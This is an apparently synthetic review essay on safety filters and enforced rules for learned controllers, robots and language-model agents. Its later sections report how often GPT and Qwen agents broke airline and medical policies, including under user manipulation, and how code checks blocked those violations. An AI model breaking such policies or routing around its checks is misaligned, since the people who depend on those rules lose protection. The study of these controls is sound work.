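How often a controller uses its fallback is a poor measure of how dangerous its network is. The reactor's controller used its fallback plan almost half the time, even though its network was nearly always safe, because the fallback usually scored slightly better on the control objective. On the quadcopter, by contrast, 72.5% of the fallbacks occurred because the network's plan would have broken a limit on the state.

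The quadcopter's network was more than 300 times larger than the reactor's but still much less reliable, since its task was harder. Hose and colleagues trained it on 9.6 million plans from the optimiser, which took 4,100 hours of processor time to compute. With ten state variables, 9.6 million plans are equivalent to a grid with only about five points per variable, so a lack of data could explain many of the network's errors. They did not try other network sizes on the same task, so their results show what the check adds to one network but not the effect of size.

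The check also relies on an exact model, an end controller and a safe first plan. In these tests, the simulated machine behaved exactly as the model predicted, and Hose and colleagues left errors in the model for future work. Later filters that also test proposals by simulation, such as the one Oh and colleagues tested in 2025 and the recovery-based shield from 2026, replace some of these parts with learned ones.

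### Giving the network less to learn

Another way to get by with a small network is to build knowledge of the task into the controller. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Phy-DRL. It adds the learner's action to that of a simple controller:

action = learned action + F × state

Here F is a fixed matrix that the engineer computes from a simplified, linear model of the machine. The learner only has to correct this controller's errors instead of learning the whole task.

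Engineers can also use physics to remove connections from the network. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a car's throttle should depend on its forward speed and rate of rotation, but not on its heading. Their network combines these three inputs into ten terms, five of which cannot affect the throttle. Deleting the connections from those five terms to the throttle leaves five weights to learn, and training cannot make the throttle depend on the excluded terms.

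The third part is a reward derived from a safety condition. Cao and colleagues define a safe region by the formula sᵀPs ≤ 1, where s is the state measured from the target and P is a matrix. The value of sᵀPs is zero at the target and 1 at the edge of the region. They choose F and P so that, if the linear model were exact, each step would reduce this value to at most α times its previous value, for some α below 1. The reward for each step is the linear model's prediction of the next value minus the actual next value. If the reward never falls below α − 1, the actual value never exceeds α − (α − 1) = 1, and the machine stays in the region. With α = 0.9, for example, the actual value can exceed the prediction by up to 0.1 at each step without the machine leaving the region.

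No filter enforces that condition, so Phy-DRL is evidence about built-in knowledge rather than external rules. The guarantee holds only if the trained network satisfies the condition everywhere in the region, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no practical way to test this.

The first test of Phy-DRL used a simulated cart that balances a pole. Phy-DRL and an ordinary learner had the same network design and trained for 75,000 steps. Phy-DRL kept the system inside the safe region from every starting point tested there. The ordinary learner and the simple controller were each safe from a much smaller set of starting points. The same network design was enough when combined with the simple controller and the new reward, so the ordinary learner's failures don't show that its network was too small.

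The second test used a simulated four-legged robot on snow and on a wet road, at two speeds each. Phy-DRL stayed within the safety limits in all four conditions after a million training steps, while the ordinary learner broke them in all four even after ten million. Cao and colleagues claim that their method needs "remarkably fewer learning parameters". The robot experiment doesn't show how much of the saving comes from any one part of the method, because the two learners differed in network, reward and training time, and only Phy-DRL had a simple controller to help it.

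Some networks can also shrink a great deal without any physics. In *MAGNets*, Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024) trained large, ordinary networks on 16 simulated tasks. For each large network, they then trained several tiny networks to reproduce the signals in its last hidden layer, and combined these signals with the large network's final weights. The combined network had on average about a ninth as many parameters as the original. They compared it with a single tiny network that imitated the large one directly.

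| Task | Large network | One tiny network | Group of tiny networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 97 | 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 280 | 247 | 260 |
| Running on two legs (half-cheetah) | 4,807 | −92 | 4,570 |
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On the pole task, the single network had only four hidden units. Adding a second network of the same size was enough to get a perfect score. All of these networks learned from a successful teacher, so they did not have to discover a good strategy. The single network's failures are therefore more likely to reflect a real shortage of capacity than the failures in most of the experiments so far, although the imitation methods also differed.

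Small networks have a safety advantage because engineers can check in advance what they will do. According to Dey and colleagues, tools that verify a network's behaviour rarely work on networks with more than 300 to 400 units, and the tiny networks in their study have at most 16. A small network may therefore need less protection from a filter.

### One filter for a weak and a strong learner

Skill can vary without any change in size. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) tested the same filter with two policies on a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

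It is hard to write a formula for when sweets will fall out of a bag, so the team trained the filter on camera images. They recorded 1,300 attempts: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which a person picked up the bag safely and 150 in which the person spilled some sweets. One network learned from these recordings to predict how the scene would change after each action. Another learned to recognise spills, using labels the researchers added by hand.

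To act before a spill becomes unavoidable, the filter assigns each predicted situation a value:

value now = the smaller of (current safety score, value after the best available action)

The safety score is negative once sweets have spilled. The value is the worst score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on, so a negative value means that a spill is unavoidable. In a simulated task with blocks, the value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the recogniser detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over. On the real arm, the filter lets an action through if the predicted next value is above 0.3 and otherwise switches to a learned fallback controller.

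Both policies learned by imitating 100 human demonstrations. For the strong policy, the person grasped the bag in the middle and lifted it without a spill. For the weak policy, the person lifted the bag by its closed end, after the researchers had sealed the opening so that nothing could fall out. The weak policy therefore learned a movement that empties an open bag. Each policy then picked up the bag 15 times with the filter and 15 times without it.

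| Policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The filter reduced the weak policy's spills by 63.6% and made them smaller. The weak policy often spilled about 85% of the bag without the filter. With it, three of the four spills were a single sweet, and the largest was 24% of the bag.

This experiment covers all four combinations in the two-by-two test, but varies skill instead of size. The interaction is seven runs out of 15, or 47 percentage points. Much of that is unavoidable, because the strong policy had only one spill for a filter to prevent. With so few runs, the remaining difference between four spills and one could easily be due to chance. The count also leaves out how often the filtered weak policy finished lifting the bag, so it doesn't show whether the filter made up for any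 lack of task skill.

The two policies differed in their training data, so the filter made up for a gap in the weak policy's demonstrations, which did not show that lifting the bag by its closed end empties it. The filter had learned this from 150 recorded spills. Its image encoder alone has 14 million parameters, so even a tiny policy would still need a computer that could run the filter.

The filter also improved performance in the simulated block task, where the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. The robot succeeded in 80% of 50 runs with the filter, compared with 64% without it, and knocked over a red block in 20% instead of 36%. A rival filter based on the estimated risk of failure was much harder to adjust. Lowering its risk limit from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 70%, and even at the lower limit it had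 more violations than Nakamura and colleagues' filter.

The filter worked only for bags that behaved like those it was trained on. It prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the training bags, but that the prediction network had not been trained on how the new bags move. They state that the filter has no formal guarantee, because each of its learned parts can be wrong.

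### The full comparison, outside control

The clearest example of the two-by-two test with network size comes from materials science, in *Polyconvex neural-network surrogates with learned paired directional features for anisotropic hyperelastic homogenization* (Ares de Parga, Corneio and colleagues, 2026). The team trained networks to predict the stress in a stretchy material with holes in it. Some networks had built-in constraints on how the stored energy can curve and grow, which keep the predictions physically reasonable under extreme deformation. The team used the same procedure to train constrained and unconstrained networks with about 1,000 and about 25,000 parameters, and repeated this for two materials. The table gives the error in the predicted stress for one of the two constrained designs.

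| Network | Parameters | Error, four holes | Error, one hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, constrained | 975 | 0.0445% | 0.621% |
| Large, constrained | 26,919 | 0.0398% | 0.607% |
| Small, unconstrained | 981 | 0.0126% | 0.0081% |
| Large, unconstrained | 25,473 | 0.0073% | 0.0052% |

Within the range of the training data, the constraints made predictions worse at both network sizes, so they did not replace any capacity. For the material with four holes, they added about 0.032 percentage points of error to both the small and large networks, so their effect hardly depended on size. For the material with one hole, they multiplied the small network's error by about 77, and using a network 27 times larger recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

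Ares de Parga and colleagues attribute the loss to how they built in the constraints. The network turns the deformation into a few features, then combines them using only functions that never decrease as a feature grows. If every feature is at least as large in one state as in another, the learned part of the energy must also be at least as large in that state, however wide the network is and even if the real material behaves differently. HardNet and the perfect filter of Oh and colleagues avoid this problem, but a filter that blocks more than necessary could limit a controller in the same way.

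The constraints did help beyond the training data. When the researchers compressed the four-hole material equally from all sides, the unconstrained models lost a basic stability property at roughly 72% of the original area, while the constrained ones kept it. In a simulated compression test on the other material, the calculation with the unconstrained model failed below 250 megapascals, while the constrained models reached 500. However, the unconstrained model for that material remained more accurate up to twice the range of the training data, so guaranteeing reasonable behaviour did not necessarily improve predictions.

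No control study seems to do the same with an enforced safety rule. Zabounidis and colleagues' comparison in Craftax comes closest, but it varied more than size, and its mask did not enforce a safety requirement. The collision-avoidance work would be a good place to start, since Christensen and colleagues have released their training code. Researchers could run networks of several sizes through simulated encounters, with and without the list of exceptions, and count the near collisions. They could also shorten the list to see how much of it each network needs.

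## Experiments that remove the rule or make it wrong

A learner trained with a filter might learn the rule and stay safe without the filter. Engineers could then use the filter only for training, or at least worry less about the filter failing in operation. Learners trained to play games with an action mask did much worse once researchers removed the mask, but an invalid action in those games only wasted a turn. Other researchers have removed filters that prevent crashes and collisions.

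### Taking the filter off a drone

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained PPO controllers to fly a simulated Crazyflie drone along a figure-eight in five seconds. The drone earns up to 1 point at each of 250 steps, depending on how close it is to the path. Its position limits are 5% tighter than the path, so following the path perfectly breaks them at the edges. A predictive safety filter plans 0.4 seconds ahead, fifty times a second.

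The team made three changes to training:

1. The filter corrects the learner's actions during training as well as in operation.
2. The learner loses points for each correction, in proportion to the square of its size.
3. Every episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

They compared these learners with others trained without the filter, some of which lost a fixed number of points for each step in which they broke a limit.

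One aim was to reduce chattering, which makes the drone shake when a learner trained without the filter keeps proposing actions that the filter has to correct. The team measured chattering by combining the step-to-step changes in motor commands over the whole flight.

| How the learner trained | Return with filter | Return without filter | Chattering with filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
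|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, no test flight broke a limit. The best learner trained with the filter scored 7% more than the learner with neither filter nor penalty, but only 2% more than the best learner trained without the filter.

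With the filter off, learners from every condition broke limits, although heavier correction penalties led to fewer violations. The two learners with the lightest penalties also could no longer do the task. A learner with a light penalty loses little reward by proposing an extreme command and letting the filter trim it, but without the filter that command presumably goes straight to the motors. The learner with a penalty of 10 earned the same average return with or without the filter, so it could fly the path unaided, but it still didn't reliably stay within the limits.

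The team also flew real Crazyflies, five times per condition, with a maximum score of 375. The learner that trained with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 scored 316, compared with 264 for the learner with neither filter nor penalty. However, a learner that trained without the filter and lost 1 point for each violation scored 312 and chattered less, so a simple penalty gave most of the benefit. The filter's clearest advantage was in training, where it reduced the share of steps that broke a limit from 14% to 6%. This would matter when training on a real machine instead of in simulation.

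### Snakes that never learned about collisions

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour before its opponent does the same, or by cutting the other snake off. While the learner's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates which turns at the next crossing are too risky. It works much like the shield in the lava world, but looks only 15 steps ahead.

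The first learner's only input was the distance to the next apple, so it could not tell where a collision might happen. After training with the shield, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield on and had no collisions. The external rule thus supplied a capability that the learner could not have acquired. When the same learner trained without the shield, it won only 54 games with the shield on, perhaps because penalties for collisions it could not foresee had disrupted its training.

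The second learner was a deep network that received the map and the positions of both snakes and apples. One version trained without a shield, and another trained with a shield that blocked any turn with a collision risk above 1%. Two more versions trained with a shield and also lost 100 points for each blocked turn, one with a threshold of 1% and the other with 50%. The table shows results for a learner whose rewards encouraged it to attack the other snake. Each version played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

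| How the learner trained | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| 1% shield | 698 | 906 |
| 1% shield, penalty for blocked turns | 776 | 919 |
| 50% shield, penalty for blocked turns | 741 | 925 |

Of the four learners, the one that trained without a shield performed best without one. It also had the fewest collisions when Könighofer and colleagues tested all four without a shield at intervals during training. A more cautious learner, which had no incentive to attack, showed the same pattern.

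Blocking alone doesn't teach safety because the learner never experiences the collision that would have followed, so a dangerous turn can look as good as any other. The penalty was meant to correct this, but it only narrowed the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the learner receives the penalty too early. An unshielded learner loses points for the move that causes a collision, whereas a shielded one loses them for a turn that might lead to a collision several moves later, which makes the connection harder to learn. The penalty was also crude. Under the stricter shield, the learner lost 100 points for a turn with a 2% risk, as many as for losing the game. On the Crazyflie, by contrast, the penalty grew with the size of the correction.

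### Withdrawing the shield gradually

If learners need to experience real consequences, engineers could expose them to those consequences gradually. Carr and colleagues tried this on six small grid worlds in which the learner has only partial information about its surroundings. They trained with a shield for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off or faded it out by lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. During the fade, the learner occasionally took a dangerous action and received the real penalty. Each episode can have at most one violation, and the table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds.

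| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield suddenly led to violations in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes, even though the learner now received the real penalties. Fading the shield out led to very few violations during and after training, though five still occurred. This is the most encouraging evidence that a learner can take over a rule, but the learner may still have had some outside help. In the corresponding comparison of rewards, it still had a program that tracked which states were consistent with its observations, so part of the engineers' model remained in use after the shield was gone.

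*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* tests a learner that practises without its shield, but only inside a learned model of the machine. If a simulated run breaks a safety limit, the run ends and the learner gets no further reward from it. After each update, the learned policy also ran without the shield in the test environment, where it was still unsafe at the end of training. The shielded system had some violations before the model was well calibrated, but none by the end of training.

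In an extreme case of dependence from the same paper, the shield intervened at every step on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The robot never fell and scored 1,000 points, the full reward for staying upright. The fallback, a simple linear controller, held it near its resting position throughout, so an untrained learner would have achieved the same score.

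### How reliable the filter has to be

Depending on a filter does no harm as long as the filter is always present and correct. With the shield on, each of the four versions of the second snake learner won between 906 and 925 games, although three were much worse at avoiding collisions on their own.

Suppose instead that the shield is off in a fraction q of games. The learner trained with the 50% shield would win 925 − 184q games per thousand, and the learner trained without a shield would win 913 − 43q. The shield-trained learner would win more only if q is below about 8.5%. Even with the shield always on, its lead is only 12 games, which could be due to chance. On a machine where a single crash is unacceptable, the tolerable q would be far smaller.

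A filter may not act because its computer fails, an operator switches it off, or a command reaches the motors by another route. Engineers who cannot rule these out should test the learner without its filter in a simulator, where violations are harmless. If the learner does badly, gradually removing the filter during training might help, but this is little use for a learner too simple to represent the danger, like the one whose only input was the distance to an apple.

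### Filters with the wrong model

A filter can also fail while it is running. For the real Crazyflie flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far the drone's next state differed from the model's prediction. The largest error was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the filter's error bound at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. The filter's guarantee therefore did not cover the largest errors they had measured.

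In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how much model error a filter can absorb. Their filter is a neural network that approximates Hamilton–Jacobi reachability for an aircraft whose opponent does everything it can to cause a collision. Like the filter for the bag of Skittles, it estimates the worst safety score ahead and takes over if the estimate is zero or less. An earlier method, DeepReach, penalises overestimates and underestimates equally in training, so its filter often overestimates safety. ConDR trains the network to underestimate safety by a margin of up to ε for each second it looks ahead. Givens and colleagues prove that a network meeting this stricter condition everywhere would never classify an unsafe state as safe, provided the true rate at which safety can change is within ε of the model's. Their trained networks meet the condition only approximately.

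In the tests, a second aircraft chased one whose controller flew straight on, so the filter had to prevent every collision. Every flight started from a state known to be safe, and the model was correct. Without a filter, 17.8% of flights ended in a collision, compared with 4.6% with DeepReach and none with ConDR. When Givens and colleagues described the same encounter with six variables instead of three, 2.1% of flights with ConDR ended in a collision. The physical problem had not changed, so the likely reason is that the six-variable version is harder for a network of the same size to learn, and a learned filter can therefore lack capability just as a learned controller can.

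Givens and colleagues then made the chasing aircraft faster and the other slower by the same percentage, without giving the filter the new speeds. They trained separate filters with margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each filter's collision rate stayed the same until the speed error roughly equalled its margin (about 5% for a margin of 0.05), then rose. With no margin, collisions increased almost as soon as the speeds changed.

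A larger margin protects against larger errors but makes the filter treat more safe states as dangerous. The match between the estimated and true unsafe regions fell roughly in proportion to the margin. A DeepReach filter could also reach zero collisions in the three-variable test if it was adjusted after training to intervene earlier, but it then had to intervene at least 60% more often than ConDR.

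Small model errors can reduce safety gradually rather than cause a sudden failure. *V-OCBF (2025)* tests a learned filter on a simulated ground vehicle over 500 episodes. The safety rate was 99.5% when the filter was built from the true dynamics, 98.3% with a learned model and 97.0% with a model trained for half as long. The drop in the safety rate is modest, as the paper says, but the failure rate rose about sixfold, from 0.5% to 3.0%.

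Filters that work from camera images usually use a learned world model to predict what will happen, and that model can be wrong without any warning. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained one on 1,500 recorded runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. In the case they illustrate, the existing filters intervened too late and the car hit an obstacle. One filter becomes more cautious when several copies of its prediction network disagree, but in the slippery zone the copies agreed on wrong predictions. Another checks whether its safety estimates are consistent with one another, but estimates from the same wrong model can be consistent too.

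Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. If recent errors have been large, it considers a wider range of possible next states and acts on the most dangerous of them. The errors rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time. This works only if the errors appear early enough, which they did not on the wet road.

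Some shields are learned from experience, without a model of the environment. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the learner a budget for expected cost, where cost measures how badly it breaks the safety rules. A network called a critic estimates the cost of each action. If the learner's choice is over budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate. For example, suppose the budget is 0.1, and the critic estimates a cost of 0.3 for the learner's choice and 0.05 for the safest action. The shield then takes the safest action 80% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1. If that action really costs 0.15, the expected cost is 0.18, almost twice the budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a limit on the expected cost during training. The limit depends on the critic's accuracy and not on the learner's skill, so the shield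 moves the need for capability from the learner to the critic.

### Filters with bad measurements

Even a filter with a perfect model needs to know the machine's current state. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, compare two ways of allowing for errors in the state estimate. Filters that check safety only at the estimated state and add a safety margin tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Others accept only actions that are safe in every state the machine might be in, and can get stuck. For example, such a filter may stop a robot that can't tell which side of a pillar's centre it is on, because no single turn works for both sides.

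Rober and colleagues' filter assumes the worst about how the robot's existing motion affects its safety, but relies on the estimate to decide which way to steer. This avoids the deadlock, but the chosen direction may be wrong. The filter can check afterwards whether the chosen action would be safe in every possible state. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a trained network, which makes the filter less cautious but removes the formal guarantee. They tested this version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, while the error in its estimate of its own position was growing. The robot hit an obstacle with a standard filter but completed the course with the new one.

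Larger margins also have side effects. *Safety Under State Uncertainty (2025)* proves that, once the measurement error exceeds a threshold, its filter can guarantee only that the system stays inside an enlarged version of the safe region. For example, a rule to stay a metre from a wall might become a rule to stay 80 centimetres away. Raising the filter's robustness settings too far makes the control signal swing sharply in response to tiny changes in the state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions (2026)* reports that the corrections that arrive with each new measurement can also make a filter chatter at the edge of the safe region, even if the learner's proposals are smooth. Allowing for larger corrections than actually occur reduced the chattering.

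Measurements can also arrive late. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built shields that consider every position another person or vehicle could have reached since the last observation. In one test, a robot collected treasures in a grid world while a child chased it. In 2,000 steps, it collected 50.1 treasures with up-to-date observations, 36.0 with a delay of one step, 34.6 with two and 30.2 with three, so the first step of delay caused most of the loss. The number of interventions rose from 117 to 182 as the delay grew.

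Cano Córdoba also tested shields of this kind in the driving simulator CARLA, with delays of up to 1.5 seconds. The driver was CARLA's standard autopilot, modified to drive more recklessly. The shield prevented every collision, both at junctions with another car and at crossings with pedestrians. These shields were designed for the delay they faced, and their models overestimated how fast the cars could accelerate and underestimated how hard they could brake. But the simulated car still occasionally reached a state for which the shield had no safe action, because the model rounded distances and speeds. No collision followed in these tests, but the guarantee no longer applied, because the shield's behaviour in such states is undefined.

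## Experiments with language-model agents, small and large

Filters for physical machines often fail because their model of the machine is wrong or their measurements are poor. Both problems are smaller for a filter around a language-model agent. An airline's database, for example, records the owner, fare and departure time of every booking, so a program can read the current state exactly and predict what a cancellation would change. The conversation with the passenger is harder to check, because code cannot easily determine whether the passenger has agreed to something.

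Hong and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, with rules built into the surrounding code and with the same rules given only in a prompt. This two-by-two design compares models by capability rather than size.

### Six checks on one cancellation

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to cancel a ticket. Hong and colleagues list six kinds of check that ordinary code can apply.

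| Check | What it does here |
|---|---|
| Schema constraint | Rejects any output that is neither a message to the passenger nor a correctly formed tool call |
| Temporal logic | Blocks every other tool until the passenger has logged in |
| Information flow | Keeps other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| API validation | Compares the passenger's ID with the ID on the ticket before cancelling |
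| User confirmation | Asks the passenger to confirm, without relying on the model to ask |
| Response template | Shows a fixed summary of the cancellation in place of the model's own wording |

When a check blocks a call, the agent receives an error message identifying the broken rule and can then try something else. The fallback is to do nothing, which is usually safe for a booking but would not be for a drone in the air.

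### A weaker and a stronger model

The airline test used 50 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which another language model plays the customer. Some customers ask for things the airline forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agents in both conditions had the full policy in their prompts.

| Model | Runs with violations, prompt only | Runs with violations, with checks | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with checks |
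|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |

The checks raised task success by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, the weaker model, and by 2 points for GPT-5. There were only 50 tasks, so these gains amount to six tasks and one task, and neither is statistically significant. Even if the gain for GPT-4o is real, GPT-4o with the checks still completed far fewer tasks than GPT-5 without them.

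The two zeros are guaranteed by the design, because Hong and colleagues counted only violations of rules that the checks enforce, and the checks reject every call that breaks one. The informative figures are 52% and 20%, which show how often each model broke rules in its prompt. To get them, the team ran the same checks in a mode that recorded violations without blocking anything. Some checks needed information that the original tools did not take as input, such as the customer's ID. For these, the team paused the run, had the model repeat the call with the extra information, and resumed from the original call. This procedure was inconclusive for 10% of the GPT-5 runs.

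Both models are also old (GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025), so the 20% figure is weak evidence about current models.

In a second test, GPT-5 acted as a voice assistant in a car. Across 100 tasks, the checks reduced runs with violations from 21% to 0% and raised task success from 59% to 72%, a statistically significant gain. The benchmark's own compliance score, which relies partly on a language model as judge, rose from 83% to 97%. Nothing guaranteed this increase in advance, so it is better evidence than the 0% violation rate.

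In the third test, GPT-5 attempted 300 tasks on medical records under three conditions. With two generic tools for sending web requests, 39% of runs broke a rule and task success was 64%. With eight specific tools, one for each type of request, but still no checks, 23% of runs broke a rule and task success was 59%. With the checks added, no runs broke a rule and task success was 67%. On 50 more tasks, in which the user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule, the violation rates under the same three conditions were 78%, 62% and 0%.

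Blocking actions did not reduce task success. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that would have finished with a wrong result instead gets an error message identifying the mistake and can try again.

Results from *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) support this explanation. The researchers added four short checks to the same 50 airline tasks and ran each task five times. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, and from 61.2% to 71.6% for GPT-5.2. The GPT-4o mini gain held up in a repeat with 15 new runs per task, but they did not repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment. The weaker model gained only 2 points more than the stronger one, and with the checks it was again about 19 points behind the stronger model without them.

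In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, no tool had reported an error. The airline's software accepted any well-formed cancellation, even a forbidden one. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks solved this task in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16, because the checks use the database records instead of the customer's claims.

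An agent still has to find another way forward after a block. In one task, GPT-4o mini kept triggering the same check and failed all five times. On tasks where a check blocked the agent at least once, success rose from 14% to 33% for GPT-4o mini and from 33% to 67% for GPT-5.2. The stronger model may make better use of a refusal, although the two sets of tasks differed.

The checks can be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with correct solutions and found that the check on cancellations had been right all 161 times, while a check on baggage allowances had been right in only 2 of 42 cases. The cancellation check accounted for nearly all of the gain. In the retail part of the benchmark, where the shop's own software already blocks forbidden changes, extra checks did not help.

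### How much of a policy code can enforce

Hong and colleagues also went through the policies of their three benchmarks sentence by sentence. They found 126 requirements on the agent's behaviour and judged that code could enforce 93 of them (74%). The counts were 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical records. All but five of the 93 need only simple checks, most often a comparison inside a tool, like the one between the two passenger IDs.

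The other 33 requirements fall into four groups. Some concern style, such as a rule that a medical assistant should stay neutral. Others forbid unsupported claims, such as a rule that the airline's agent may pass on only information that came from the customer or a tool. Some prescribe a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The rest depend on common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires a judgment about what counts as asking.

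An engineer can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can enforce. Hong and colleagues give the example of blocking the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This would prevent unprompted offers, but it would also keep the tools blocked when a customer writes "I want money for the delay".

The 74% depends on which policies the team examined. No suitable policy existed for the medical benchmark, so the team had language models write one, partly through an automated hazard analysis. They left out ten of the 34 enforceable rules because writing the checks required medical knowledge the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. If an expert had supplied that knowledge for the rules, the model would not have needed it.

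Five benchmarks had checkable rules for the agent as a whole. All five tested agents with narrow jobs, four of them in customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. An airline's agent has a short list of tools, and an engineer can work out what each one must never do, but an agent with a command line and internet access can do the same harm in many different ways.

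Even for narrow jobs, the requirements may be too inconsistent to turn into code. Hong and colleagues tried to recover rules from a benchmark for sales software and found two nearly identical questions about whether a potential customer was worth pursuing. To be scored correct, the agent had to answer one and refuse the other on privacy grounds, so no single rule could satisfy both.

### The safety chip

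Enforced rules for language models go back at least to *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), in which Yang, Raman and colleagues applied them to a robot planner. The planner, GPT-4, chose one action at a time, such as "walk to bookshelf". A person wrote the rules in English, a language model translated them into temporal logic, and an expert checked the formulas. A program then tested each proposed action against them. If an action broke a rule, the program rejected it, and a language model wrote an explanation to help the planner choose again.

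In one task, the robot had to fetch a book from a bedside table, but a rule required it to visit the bookshelf first. The planner proposed going straight to the table, received an explanation and then sent the robot to the bookshelf. Another rule required a robot that had been in the hallway to visit a statue later. When the planner tried to finish without this visit, the program did not let it. This rule is close to a liveness requirement, and the program could only wait for the planner to propose the visit.

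The team tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each, and then on two tasks with a real four-legged robot and up to ten rules.

| How the planner got the rules | Simulation: tasks completed | Simulation: safe runs | Real robot: tasks completed | Real robot: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 100% | 56% | 98% | 34% |
| Enforced, formulas unchecked | 88% | 94% | not tested | not tested |
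| Enforced, formulas checked by an expert | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

On the real robot, the planner with the rules in its prompt had no safe runs when there were more than five. With formulas that no expert had checked, 6% of simulated runs were unsafe and task success fell, because some formulas did not match the meaning of the English sentences. The 100% figure also depends on the program always having the correct state of the room, which the simulator supplied and the team largely assumed on the real robot.

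### Open models from 0.8 to 32 billion parameters

The safety chip experiments used GPT-4, the most capable model of its day, so they did not test whether rules can make a small model good enough. Researchers can test this with openly released models, whose sizes are public.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three Qwen3 models from Alibaba on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. One of their rules lets the agent open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer.

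Their system works a little like an action mask. While an open model is writing a tool call, a logic solver checks whether the call would break a rule. If it would, the system has the model rewrite that part, with a penalty on the rejected version. Commercial models do not give outsiders this much control, so the system rejects the whole call and asks for another. If the model produces no acceptable call within a set number of attempts, the system issues a harmless error call.

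The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Retail, no enforcement | Retail, enforced | Airline, no enforcement | Airline, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5 | 52.8 | 14.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5 | 53.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 42.0 | 43.5 |

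This is the strongest evidence for substitution among language-model agents. On the airline tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model with enforced rules did as well as GPT-5 without them. The gain from rules was larger for the small model than for GPT-5, by 22 points on the airline tasks and 28 points on the retail tasks. On the retail tasks, however, the small model with rules still scored 29 points below GPT-5 without them.

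The airline result is less impressive for two reasons. First, no model scored above 44%, so the tasks leave little room for a strong model to show its advantage. Reddy and colleagues note that labelling errors in an earlier release of the airline tasks capped measured performance, which may partly explain the low scores. Second, the score counts a completed task as a failure if the agent broke a rule. Qwen3-8B broke a rule in 77% of its retail runs without enforcement, so some of its gain may come from tasks it could already complete, but not within the rules.

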